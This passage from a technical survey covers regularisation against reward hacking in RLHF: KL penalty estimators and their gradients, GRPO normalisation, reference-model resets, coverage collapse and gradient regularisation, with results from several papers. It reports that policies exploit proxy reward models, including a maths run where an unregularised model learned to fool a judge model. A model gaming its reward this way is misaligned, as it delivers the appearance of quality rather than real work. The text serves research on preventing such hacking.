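The best argument for the penalty is that it limits damage without anyone having to know what the hack will be. If a policy's KL divergence from the reference model is $K$, a behaviour with reference probability $q$ can have a new probability $p$ only if

$$p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\le K$$

At a KL divergence of $K=1$ nat, a behaviour that appears in one in a thousand of the reference model's responses can rise to at most 22% of the policy's responses, and a one-in-a-million behaviour to about 10%. This limit holds however wrong the reward model is, but it loosens quickly as $K$ grows. At $K=6.9$, the one-in-a-thousand behaviour can make up every response, and trained policies can drift much further than that over a whole response. SignCert-PO also needed a KL penalty, because the gold reward collapsed when $\beta$ was too small.

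The best argument against relying on a KL penalty is that the policy still optimises the wrong objective, only less strongly. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that staying near a reference model suppresses useful improvement and obscures the question of what to optimise. Their method has no explicit KL penalty. It considers a range of plausible rewards around the proxy and minimises the worst-case regret, the gap between the chosen policy and the best policy for the same plausible reward. Its gold reward peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. Optimising the worst-case reward itself reached only 0.79, so pessimism about the reward can limit improvement as much as staying near the reference model can. These peak values are a poor guide to how far each method's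 gold reward falls afterwards.

Fixing errors in the reward can help more than constraining the policy, if the fixes target the right errors. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, the checker accepted two wrong answers per problem, one shared by all problems and one unique to each. Removing the shared answer fixed as many errors as removing the unique ones, but it led to 98.7% accuracy after training, compared with 90.9%. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points.

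A KL penalty can also be selective if it uses outside information about which scores to doubt. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which studies image generators, argues that only samples with misleading rewards need a penalty. The method ranks each image within its batch by the proxy reward and by two other reward models, and treats an image as suspicious if the proxy ranks it much higher than the others do. In the paper's experiments, applying the KL penalty to the most suspicious 10% or so was enough to prevent hacking, and it left the policy free to improve on the rest. The method relies on the two extra reward models for evidence that an ordinary KL penalty lacks, so it would miss any exploit that fools all three models.

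## How the KL penalty is computed and where it enters the update

Training code estimates the KL penalty from sampled tokens, because computing it exactly for whole responses would mean summing over every text the model could write. Developers choose a formula for the estimate and whether to put it in the reward or the training loss. Lambert describes a KL penalty on generated samples as the most popular regulariser in RLHF as of 2026, but some common combinations of formula and placement don't penalise the reverse KL divergence, and one penalises nothing.

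### Three formulas for one quantity

For a sampled token $y_t$, let $u_t=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)/\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$, so $u_t$ is below 1 if the trained model uses the token more than the reference model does. The three usual estimates, from a 2020 blog post by John Schulman, are

$$k_1=-\log u_t,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log u_t)^2,\qquad k_3=u_t-1-\log u_t$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible. The policy gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the reference model gives each 50%.

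| Estimate | Token A (80%) | Token B (20%) | Average over the policy's samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 |

The true KL divergence is 0.193, so k1 and k3 are unbiased and k2 is slightly too low. The term $u_t-1$ in k3 averages to zero, so it does not change the mean, but it makes every value non-negative and reduces the spread. If the goal is only to monitor drift, k3 is a good choice.

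*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* reduces the noise with a Rao-Blackwellised estimator, which averages the log ratio over all possible next tokens instead of using only the sampled one. In the example, it returns 0.193 whichever token is sampled. Its variance is never higher than that of k1. In fine-tuning for positive or negative sentiment, models trained with the matching gradient estimator were more often on the frontier of reward against KL divergence. Comparing models by this frontier is better than comparing their accuracy at equal $\beta$, although the reward is still the proxy.

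### An unbiased value can have a biased gradient

With the penalty in the reward, the code subtracts $\beta k$ from the score and treats it as a fixed number, as PPO does in RLHF. With the penalty in the loss, the code differentiates $\beta k$ directly, as GRPO originally did. The weights affect both the value of $k$ and how often each token comes up, so the full gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[k]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]}_{\text{from the reward}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta k\big]}_{\text{from the loss}}$$

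Putting the KL penalty in either the reward or the loss gives only one part of its gradient. When k1 is in the reward, the missing part is $\nabla_\theta k_1=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which averages to zero for the same reason that a baseline term does. k1 in the reward therefore gives the full expected gradient, and k1 in the loss contributes only noise.

For k2, the derivative is $\nabla_\theta k_2=\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which equals $k_1\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. So k2 in the loss gives the same on-policy update as k1 in the reward, even though k2 is the only biased estimator of the KL value. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* proves this equivalence and considers these two the sound ways to implement the penalty.

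For k3, the derivative is $(1-u_t)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, and its average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[(1-u_t)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]=-\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\Vert\pi_\theta)$$

This is the gradient of the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's samples instead of the policy's.

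The next table gives the expected gradient for token A's logit in the two-token example. Training moves the logit against this gradient, so a positive value lowers token A's probability back towards 50%.

| Formula and place | Expected gradient |
|---|---|
| Exact reverse KL | 0.222 |
| k1 in the reward | 0.222 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.222 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.300 |
| k3 in the reward | −0.078 |
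| k3 in both | 0.222 |

Using k3 in the reward moves the policy further from the reference model. Token B is already too rare, but its penalty is 0.584 while token A's is 0.095, so training makes B rarer still. k1 avoids this because it is negative for B, which gives B a bonus.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derived the gradients of all three estimates when used in the loss and found affected code in several open-source projects. They also showed that k3 in the loss works as a penalty only by accident, because all of its pull towards the reference model comes from the term $u_t-1$, which was included to reduce noise. Multiplying this term by any constant leaves the estimated value unbiased but multiplies the expected gradient by that constant.

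### What k3 in the loss optimises

Tang and Munos give the policy that maximises reward minus $\beta$ times the forward KL divergence:

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. In their small experiments, training with k3 in the loss converged to this policy and not to the exponential formula of the previous section. The difference matters a lot for rare hacks. The table repeats the earlier example, in which a hack scores 3 points above every other response.

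| β | Hack at 0.1%, reverse KL | Hack at 0.1%, forward KL | Hack at 10%, reverse KL | Hack at 10%, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 67% | 69% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 83% | 98% | 85% |
| 0.3 | 96% | 90% | almost 100% | 91% |

Under the forward divergence, a rare hack with a lead of $\Delta$ ends up with a probability of about $1-\beta/\Delta$ whenever $\beta$ is smaller than $\Delta$, almost regardless of how rare it was. The forward divergence penalises the policy for dropping responses the reference model gives, but barely penalises it for adding new ones. It still preserves some ordinary responses, so the hack stops at 90% in the last row.

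These figures treat a response as a single choice, but GRPO applies k3 to each token. The same weakness appears there in the coefficient of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ for each sampled token.

| Token's probability compared with the reference model | k2 in the loss | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times as high | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| 10 times as high | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 times as high | 0.095 | 0.091 |
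| One tenth | −2.3 | −9 |
| One hundredth | −4.6 | −99 |

The two columns agree near the reference model, so k3 is a reasonable approximation for small drift. For an overused token, however, the push back from k3 never exceeds $\beta$. With $\beta=0.04$, this limit is small compared with the GRPO advantage of 1.67 for the padded summary in the running example. I expect the limit to matter most for exploits that begin with one very unusual token, and much less for drift spread thinly over hundreds of tokens.

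Underused tokens have the opposite problem, because their multiplier has no upper limit and can become huge. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's report on that model, says these huge multipliers made updates noisy and training unstable.

### Costs that come later in the response

A token also affects which tokens follow it, and therefore how much KL cost the rest of the response incurs. With k1 in the reward, the weight on each token includes these later costs:

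$$\beta\sum_{j\ge t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid s_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid s_j)}$$

The sum of log ratios runs from the current token through the last token of the response, but a penalty that the code differentiates token by token includes only the first term. Using k2 in the loss is exactly equivalent to using k1 if the code squares the log ratio of the whole response. Most code works on single tokens, so k2 in the loss matches a k1 penalty that leaves out the log ratios of later tokens.

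Suppose a token with a log ratio of 0.1 starts a padded passage, and each of the next 100 tokens has a log ratio of 0.05. At $\beta=0.04$, the opening token's penalty is 0.204 with k1 in the reward and 0.004 with a token-level loss. The token-level loss still gives each later token a small penalty, but it barely penalizes the choice that led to them.

In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) add the missing KL terms back. Their method, FRPO, computes the GRPO advantage from the original reward and then subtracts the sum above. They trained three Qwen3 models on about 12,000 maths problems and measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct. On AIME 2025, the 30-billion-parameter model reached 45.2% with FRPO and 22.0% with the KL penalty in the loss. The 4-billion-parameter model did worse with FRPO, reaching 42.2% compared with 50.9% for the loss penalty.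 The formula is right, but these results don't show that using it reliably improves accuracy.

### A Comedy of Estimators

The most systematic experiment is by Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 competition problems in the MATH training set, using RLOO with five responses per prompt. They tried k1 and k3, but not k2, in the reward and in the loss, at $\beta$ values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

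| Formula and place | Result in training |
|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Unstable at some β with Qwen, and at every β except 0.1 with Llama |
| k3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Stable |

The instability with k1 in the loss is a little surprising, since its expected gradient is zero. Shah and colleagues suggest that the added noise is enough to disrupt training. A figure caption in the paper lists one of these runs, Qwen at $\beta=0.1$, as unstable, but the text describes it as stable. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse with k3 in the reward to bias and variance. The two-token example suggests that the bias can give the penalty the wrong sign, an error that can then reinforce itself.

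They then compared the two stable settings on two sets of maths problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. At $\beta=0.05$, k1 in the reward did better than k3 in the loss by these average relative margins:

| Model | Maths | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

A further test supports the idea that the gradient is responsible. Putting k3 in both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient, and at $\beta=0.1$ this setting also beat k3 in the loss alone. On the science questions, it did best of all the settings.

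The comparison is weak because the same $\beta$ does not constrain the policy equally under each setting. Larger values of $\beta$ lowered accuracy throughout, so a setting that constrains the policy more will look worse for that reason alone. Policies trained with k3 in the loss stayed closer to the reference model in forward KL divergence, as expected from the derivation. A plot of accuracy against reverse KL divergence would help show whether a setting has lower accuracy only because it constrains the policy more.

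The rewards came from checking answers, so the proxy and true rewards were nearly the same. The experiment measured stability and accuracy, not reward hacking. In a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, having no KL penalty worked best, which is unsurprising when the reward has few errors to exploit. With a preference reward model, the setting that gave the best accuracy here could also let the policy exploit the reward fastest.

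### Dividing the reward but not the penalty

In its original form, GRPO divides the reward by the group's standard deviation and puts the KL penalty in the loss, where nothing divides it. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) still uses this arrangement. Leaving clipping and response length aside, the weight on a token is

$$\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_G}-\beta c_t=\frac{1}{\sigma_G}\Big[(r_i-\bar r)-\beta\sigma_G\,c_t\Big]$$

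where $c_t$ is the penalty's multiplier from the earlier table, $1-u_t$ for k3. The factor in front changes how much the prompt counts. Inside the brackets is the update on raw rewards, with a penalty coefficient of $\beta\sigma_G$ in place of $\beta$. For a given $\beta$, the effective coefficient therefore shrinks as the scores in a group move closer together.

| Group | Standard deviation | Effective coefficient at β = 0.04 |
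|---|---|---|
| Four summaries (0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 1.3) | 0.418 | 0.017 |
| Near-tie (0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.63) | 0.0187 | 0.00075 |
| Pass or fail, half succeed | 0.5 | 0.020 |
| Pass or fail, 1% succeed | 0.0995 | 0.004 |

Under GRPO, the penalty is weakest relative to the reward in near-ties, where the reward model's scores contain the least information. In the near-tie above, the best answer leads the mean by 0.03. Under Dr. GRPO with k3 in the loss, the penalty's push against an overused token can reach 0.04, enough to cancel that lead. Under GRPO, the same answer has an advantage of 1.60, which is far too large for a push of 0.04 to cancel. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's update that rises as a prompt's reward variance falls, so restraining the update would also be most useful on these prompts.

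Earlier papers make parts of this argument. *Plan-R1* (2025), a paper on trajectory planning, notes that rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation at least doubles the advantages. If someone tunes $\beta$ with this division in place and then removes the division, the KL term can dominate and suppress learning. Yao and colleagues show that for pass-or-fail rewards, the division rescales the reward's gradient but not the KL penalty's.

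FRPO deliberately does not divide the KL penalty by $\sigma_G$. It takes GRPO's stretched success rate as the objective, and relative to that objective the coefficient is always $\beta$. The coefficient becomes $\beta\sigma_G$ only if the goal is to maximise the average reward. Either goal is defensible when the reward is an exact answer check. For a preference reward model, I find maximising the average reward more natural, since a near-tie in rewards is no reason to let the policy move more freely.

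No known experiment tests whether this interaction increases reward hacking, so it remains a derivation. Its practical size is also uncertain because all prompts share the same model weights, so the penalty on prompts with widely spread scores may also restrain the policy on prompts with nearly tied scores. A direct test would compare the gold reward of standard GRPO with that of a version that also divides the KL term by $\sigma_G$, which keeps GRPO's weighting of prompts but restores a constant $\beta$.

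### The penalty inside a divided reward

GRPO can subtract the KL penalty from the reward before normalising. The advantages then come from $r_i-\beta L_i$, where $L_i$ is the log ratio of response $i$. The division applies to both terms, so the KL term has weight $\beta$ relative to the reward in every group. However, the divisor now also depends on the spread of the KL penalties.

Including the KL penalty in the reward before GRPO normalizes it causes serious problems when the task rewards tie. Suppose four answers are all correct and have log ratios of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Ordinary GRPO gives each an advantage of zero. With the penalty in the reward, the answers differ only in their KL penalties, and dividing by the spread of those penalties gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Apart from the small constant that prevents division by zero, $\beta$ cancels, so a tiny coefficient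 has the same effect as a large one. Early in training, these log ratios are little more than noise.

Yao and colleagues found that training with this arrangement collapsed for all three Qwen3 models in their maths experiments. They attribute the collapse to the distorted objective. The tied groups may also have contributed, since pass-or-fail rewards often tie. Shah and colleagues also put k1 in the reward, but they used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the spread, and their training was stable. The two papers used different models and settings, so this contrast is suggestive at best.

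Another argument against combining the reward and KL penalty, from *ARES* (2025), is that the penalty adds variance to the comparison between responses. It does so even without division by the standard deviation, but RLOO and Dr. GRPO, which omit that division, at least keep the added variance proportional to $\beta$.

### Samples from an older policy

Everything so far assumes that the current policy generated the samples. But training often takes several steps on one batch, and in asynchronous systems the policy keeps changing while other machines are still generating samples. The standard correction multiplies each token's term by an importance weight, $w_t=\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the sample. GRPO applies this weight to the advantage but not to the KL term.

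*DeepSeek-V3.2* applies it to both, and replaces k3 in the loss with $w_tk_3$. This also repairs the gradient for fresh samples. When $w_t=1$, differentiating the product gives

$$\nabla_\theta(w_tk_3)=k_3\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta+(1-u_t)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta=k_1\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$$

which is the correct gradient for that token. The code must differentiate through the weight for this to work, and the costs of later tokens are still missing. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) proves the same result for an estimator it calls K3++.

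DeepSeek used this penalty in a training stage that combined maths, agent tasks and general requests graded by a reward model, so it is relevant to RLHF. DeepSeek reports no ablation of the change, but says that the best penalty strength differs between domains and that a weak penalty or none can work better for maths. DeepSeek subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the $\beta\sigma_G$ effect does not arise.

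*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same missing weight in GRPO and derives corrected losses for both directions of the KL divergence. The full method gained up to 6 percentage points over DAPO on AIME problems, but it also truncates large importance weights and updates the reference model during training, so the gain can't all be attributed to the corrected penalty.

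An exact correction for a whole response would need the product of all its token weights, which varies enormously for long responses. Shah and colleagues therefore tested the simple penalties on old samples without this correction. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on number puzzles with Dr. GRPO and $\beta=0.005$, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 (roughly, how many updates the samples lag behind). Training was unstable without a penalty, but either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss made it stable. A penalty can therefore be useful even when the reward is reliable.

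Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, give a theoretical reason why k1 in the reward can still work with old samples. At the best policy $\pi^*$, the closed formula of the previous section makes the reward minus the KL cost the same for every response. Subtracting the group mean therefore gives advantages of zero, whichever policy generated the samples, and the update leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged. This doesn't guarantee that training reaches $\pi^*$. The argument also fails if the code divides by the group's standard deviation, because that number approaches zero near $\pi^*$ and dividing by it magnifies any remaining noise.

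The penalty can instead measure divergence from the policy that generated the samples. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) does this and fits the log ratio between the new and old policies by regression, which needs no importance weights or separate reference model. For reward hacking, the more important effect is that the penalty limits only how far each update can go, so many small updates can still take the model arbitrarily far from where it started.

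## Resetting the reference model and penalising the gradient

With a fixed reference model, every improvement moves the policy further away and increases its KL penalty. A reference reset removes this accumulated penalty by copying the policy's current weights into the reference model every $R$ steps. The KL divergence returns to zero, and training continues with the same $\beta$.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, describes several earlier versions of the idea. Elastic Reset, from 2023, resets the policy instead of the reference. It keeps a moving average of the policy's weights, and every $R$ steps it replaces the policy with that average and resets the average to the initial model. TR-DPO resets the reference in DPO, a method that trains on preference pairs without a reward model.

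ProRL, a 2025 method for long runs of reasoning training, added reference-model resets to policy-gradient training with a KL penalty. Its developers found that the penalty eventually dominated the loss, so they reset the reference model when the reward stopped rising. They did this to keep the policy learning rather than to prevent reward hacking.

### The same optimum as a weaker penalty

Suppose training reaches the exact optimum before each reset. By the closed formula for the KL-penalised optimum, each stage multiplies the probability of a response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. After $i$ stages,

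$$\pi_i(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{i-1}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{i\,r(y)/\beta}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta/i}\right)$$

This is the optimum for a single penalty with coefficient $\beta/i$ and the original reference model, so five stages at $\beta=0.3$ lead to the same policy as one long run at $\beta=0.06$.

On this account, resets only delay a hack. In the earlier example, the hack starts at 0.1% and scores 3 points above every other response. With $\beta=1$, its probability rises to 2% after one stage, 29% after two and 89% after three. The KL limit on how common a behaviour can become also applies only within a stage, because each new stage starts from the policy the last one produced.

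### Resets on TL;DR

Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on TL;DR summaries, using an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to label about 278,000 response pairs for training the proxy reward models. They used Dr. GRPO with eight responses per prompt and reset the reference model every 200 steps. The table shows the percentage of summaries that the gold model rated above a reference summary.

| Model | Before RL | DPO | TR-DPO | Dr. GRPO, fixed reference | Dr. GRPO, resets |
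|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets added 8 to 16 points for three of the models and nothing for Qwen 1.5B, which already did well with a fixed reference. Resets made little difference to DPO. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this is because DPO has no reward model with sharp peaks to exploit.

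For Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues tried six fixed values of $\beta$ from 0.03 to 0.08, and none matched resets when they plotted gold reward against KL divergence from the initial model. This suggests that resets do more than weaken the penalty, since otherwise a smaller fixed $\beta$ should do as well. By contrast, Gao and colleagues found that an ordinary KL penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve it followed without the penalty.

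The most informative comparison is between two runs that had similar proxy rewards after 1,200 steps, one with resets at $\beta=0.3$ and one with a fixed reference at $\beta=0.06$. The run with resets had a much higher gold reward, so it exploited the reward model less, even though the formula gives both runs nearly the same optimal policy. (Six stages at $\beta=0.3$ correspond to a fixed $\beta$ of 0.05, which the sweep also included.)

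Ackermann and colleagues also tried keeping the original reference and lowering the coefficient to $\beta/i$ in stage $i$. This schedule beat a fixed $\beta$ but did not beat resetting the reference. They think resetting helps by keeping the policy near a good region it has already found, which a weaker pull towards the initial model can't do.

The way they computed the KL penalty doesn't explain why resets gave better results. They put the penalty in the loss, using the standard estimate in TRL, a common training library. If that was k3, TRL's usual choice for GRPO, the penalty's gradient was that of the forward KL divergence, and the $\beta/i$ rule doesn't hold for it. In the example with $\beta=1$, two stages would then take the rare hack to 91%, compared with 83% for one stage at $\beta=0.5$, so resets would be slightly more prone to hacking.

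In the Pythia 1B run, the gradient's norm (its overall size) spiked after each reset while the proxy reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the norm fell, and so did the reward model's loss on the policy's own responses, measured with gold labels. Each new stage therefore began with a more accurate reward model, which is why Ackermann and colleagues train well past the point where the reward stops rising. Longer stages generally gave better results, but 400 steps per reset took too much compute.

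### Coverage collapse

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why the path matters. It defines response coverage as the average number of samples a policy needs to produce a best-scoring response, so lower is better. If each sample has a 5% chance of being such a response, coverage is 20. The paper proves that ordinary policy-gradient training can make coverage exponentially worse while the average reward rises.

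In a simple example, a policy chooses among three answers, each with its own logit. The best scores 1 and has a probability of 5%, a decent one scores 0.9 and has 65%, and a bad one scores 0 and has 30%. The best answer has the largest advantage, +0.365 compared with +0.265 for the decent one. But a logit's gradient is probability times advantage, so the decent answer's gradient is about nine times as large, and its probability rises while both of the others fall. After five gradient steps of size 1, the average reward has risen from 0.64 to 0.81, but the probability of the best answer has fallen from 5% to 3.7%.

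Huang and colleagues construct a worst case in which the base model needs at most six samples to find the best answer. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum reward, training must still pass through policies that need about $e^{c/\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$ samples to find that answer, for some constant $c$, and the number of updates grows in proportion. This happens with exact gradients, so sampling noise isn't the cause.

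A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't help either. To allow a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, $\beta$ has to be about as small as $\varepsilon$, and a penalty that weak has no noticeable effect until the best answer is already very rare.

Resetting the reference model allows a strong KL penalty in every stage. If each stage is solved exactly, it multiplies the best answer's probability by a larger factor than any other answer's, so the best answer never becomes less likely. After $i$ stages, the gap to the maximum reward is at most $\beta\log C/i$, where $C$ is the base model's coverage. For $C=6$ and $\beta=1$, 18 stages bring the gap below 0.1.

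The theorem allows only small errors in each stage. With the same numbers, it requires 25 stages, each ending within about a millionth of a nat of its optimum. It then guarantees that, on at least three quarters of prompts, the best answer stays at least half as likely as under the base model. Two hundred noisy steps on a language model are unlikely to get that close to the optimum.

Huang and colleagues also prove that the number of updates required by a version of PPO with resets and no clipping grows only polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$. The proof assumes that the policy adjusts weights on fixed features and that the reward is linear in those features. They count ProRL and DeepSeek's published training procedures among the practical methods with this structure.

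This theory helps explain how two methods with the same optimum can behave so differently, but not why resets reduced over-optimisation, because it does not distinguish proxy from true reward. If a hack scores highest, it is the "best" response whose probability resets preserve. Coverage collapse could even protect against a rare hack by making it too unlikely to be sampled and reinforced. Better coverage should also mainly help a policy gain proxy reward faster, but the TL;DR run with resets gained gold reward at a similar proxy reward.

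### From flat optima to accurate rewards

Ackermann and colleagues offer an explanation that does involve reward errors. An optimum is flat if small changes to the policy's weights hardly lower the expected reward, and sharp if they lower it a lot. They argue that reward hacks tend to be at sharp optima, where, for instance, one odd piece of formatting earns a high score that similar responses don't get.

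The argument for penalising the size of the gradient during training starts from earlier work on supervised learning, which established that the penalty favours flat optima. At a flat optimum, a small shift in what the policy produces can't change the proxy reward much, so the policy rarely produces two similar responses with very different scores. If the true reward changes smoothly, such differences in score are errors in the reward model, so a policy that avoids them stays where the reward model is more accurate.

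The last step has a precise form. Suppose the true reward is Lipschitz, meaning that responses at a distance of at most $\delta$ differ in true reward by at most $L\delta$. Let $P$ be the probability that two responses from the policy are that close but differ by more than $K$ in proxy reward, with $K>L\delta$. The reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's responses then exceeds the loss of the true reward by at least

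$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P$$

The bound follows because, in such a pair, the better response has at most a $\sigma(L\delta)$ chance of winning under the true reward, while the reward model gives the response it scores higher a chance above $\sigma(K)$. With $L\delta=0.5$ and $K=3$, these limits are 62% and 95%. If a tenth of pairs are like this, the excess loss is at least 0.022.

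This proves that sharp peaks imply errors, but it doesn't prove that flat regions are free of them. The second step also assumes a policy that picks a point in a continuous space and adds Gaussian noise, whereas a language model picks from discrete tokens. Distance between texts has no obvious definition, and smoothness is doubtful for some tasks. For example, changing one digit of a maths answer hardly alters the text but can make a right answer wrong.

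### The finite-difference update

Gradient regularisation replaces the KL penalty with a cost on the squared gradient norm, so training maximises

$$J(\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\rVert^2$$

The gradient of the extra term is $\gamma H g$, where $g$ is the policy gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $J$. Computing $H$ for a language model is out of the question, but the update needs only its product with $g$, which two gradients can approximate:

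$$Hg\approx\frac{g-\nabla_\theta J(\theta-\varepsilon g)}{\varepsilon}$$

Training computes the gradient on a batch, moves the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers reward, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. It then restores the weights and applies $g-\gamma Hg$. In the maths experiments below, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ were both 0.001, so $g$ cancels (apart from clipping) and the update is the gradient at the shifted weights.

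The method adds little to training time. On eight GPUs, generating a batch took 7.4 seconds, and the update took 0.15 seconds instead of 0.06. Reusing the responses is an approximation, since the shifted policy would generate different ones. But in an ablation with Pythia 1B, reuse reached a win rate of 58.4% at its best setting, compared with 53.0% for fresh samples. Fresh samples also add noise and nearly double the running time.

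The main comparisons leave out a result from that ablation. The 58.4% is on TL;DR with a gold model, where the same Pythia model reached 62.2% with a tuned KL penalty and 78.1% with resets. This isn't a fair comparison, since the runs may have differed in length and tuning, but it's a reason to doubt that direct gradient regularisation always improves on resets.

### Results with a reward model and with a judge

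The main RLHF test used AlpacaFarm. GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the preference data and judged the results. Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of each method and stopped each run early, based on win rates during training. The table gives the percentage of answers that beat a reference answer.

| Regularisation | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
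| None | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

Gradient regularisation did best at every model size, but its lead is large only at 3 billion parameters. Extra tuning doesn't explain that lead, because only one value of $\gamma$ was tried at this size, compared with two of $\beta$ for the KL penalty and three for resets.

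Two repeats of the whole 1.5B pipeline used new reward models. Across the three pipelines, gradient regularisation scored 28.3%, 29.2% and 40.2%, compared with 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5% for the KL penalty and 22.3%, 27.1% and 42.4% for resets. Resets scored highest only in the third pipeline, which had the most accurate reward model. The choice of pipeline affected scores far more than the choice of regulariser. Because each run was stopped early, the results don't show what would have happened later in training.

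The clearest evidence about hacking comes from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The reward depended on correctness and formatting. Either an exact check or a judge model with 1.5 billion parameters assessed correctness, and neither version used human preferences. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

| Regularisation | Exact check, 0.5B | Exact check, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
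|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularisation, the larger model learned to fool the judge and lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. Gradient regularisation prevented this better than the KL penalty, but the 8-point gap to the exact check suggests the judge's errors still did some harm. Ackermann and colleagues reused $\beta=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.001$ from the RLHF experiments without tuning them for maths, so a stronger KL penalty might have done better with the judge.

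With the exact check, regularisation helped partly because of the balance between rewards. The formatting terms were worth up to 3 points and correctness only 2, and formatting is easier to learn. The unregularised policy optimised formatting more, while the regularised one formatted its answers slightly worse but solved more problems.

On the harder MATH problems, gradient regularisation raised accuracy from 54.8% to 57.6%. Without it, accuracy on the hardest fifth of questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3% after the first 250 steps. Ackermann and colleagues call this drop a form of reward hacking, but the reward was based on a correct check of the answers, so it looks more like uneven learning.

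The best support for the theory is a run in which strong gradient regularisation lowered the reward model's loss on the policy's responses below its starting value. KL penalties and resets never did this. A lower loss doesn't prove that the reward model was more accurate, because it can also mean that the policy's responses differed more clearly in quality and were easier to rank.

### When the flat optimum is the hack

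Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularisation could favour optima that are flat but wrong. If the proxy reward has such optima, the method could cause reward hacking, and monitoring the gradient norm would give false reassurance. They know of no reward with such optima, and in their work with the judge they saw the norm rise as hacking began.

A simple example is a policy that has collapsed completely onto one hack. Its advantages are all zero, so its gradient is zero and it is as flat as a policy can be.

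A policy with one logit shows how the regulariser behaves on the way there. It produces a hack with probability $p$ and otherwise an ordinary answer that scores $\Delta$ less. The update to the logit is proportional to

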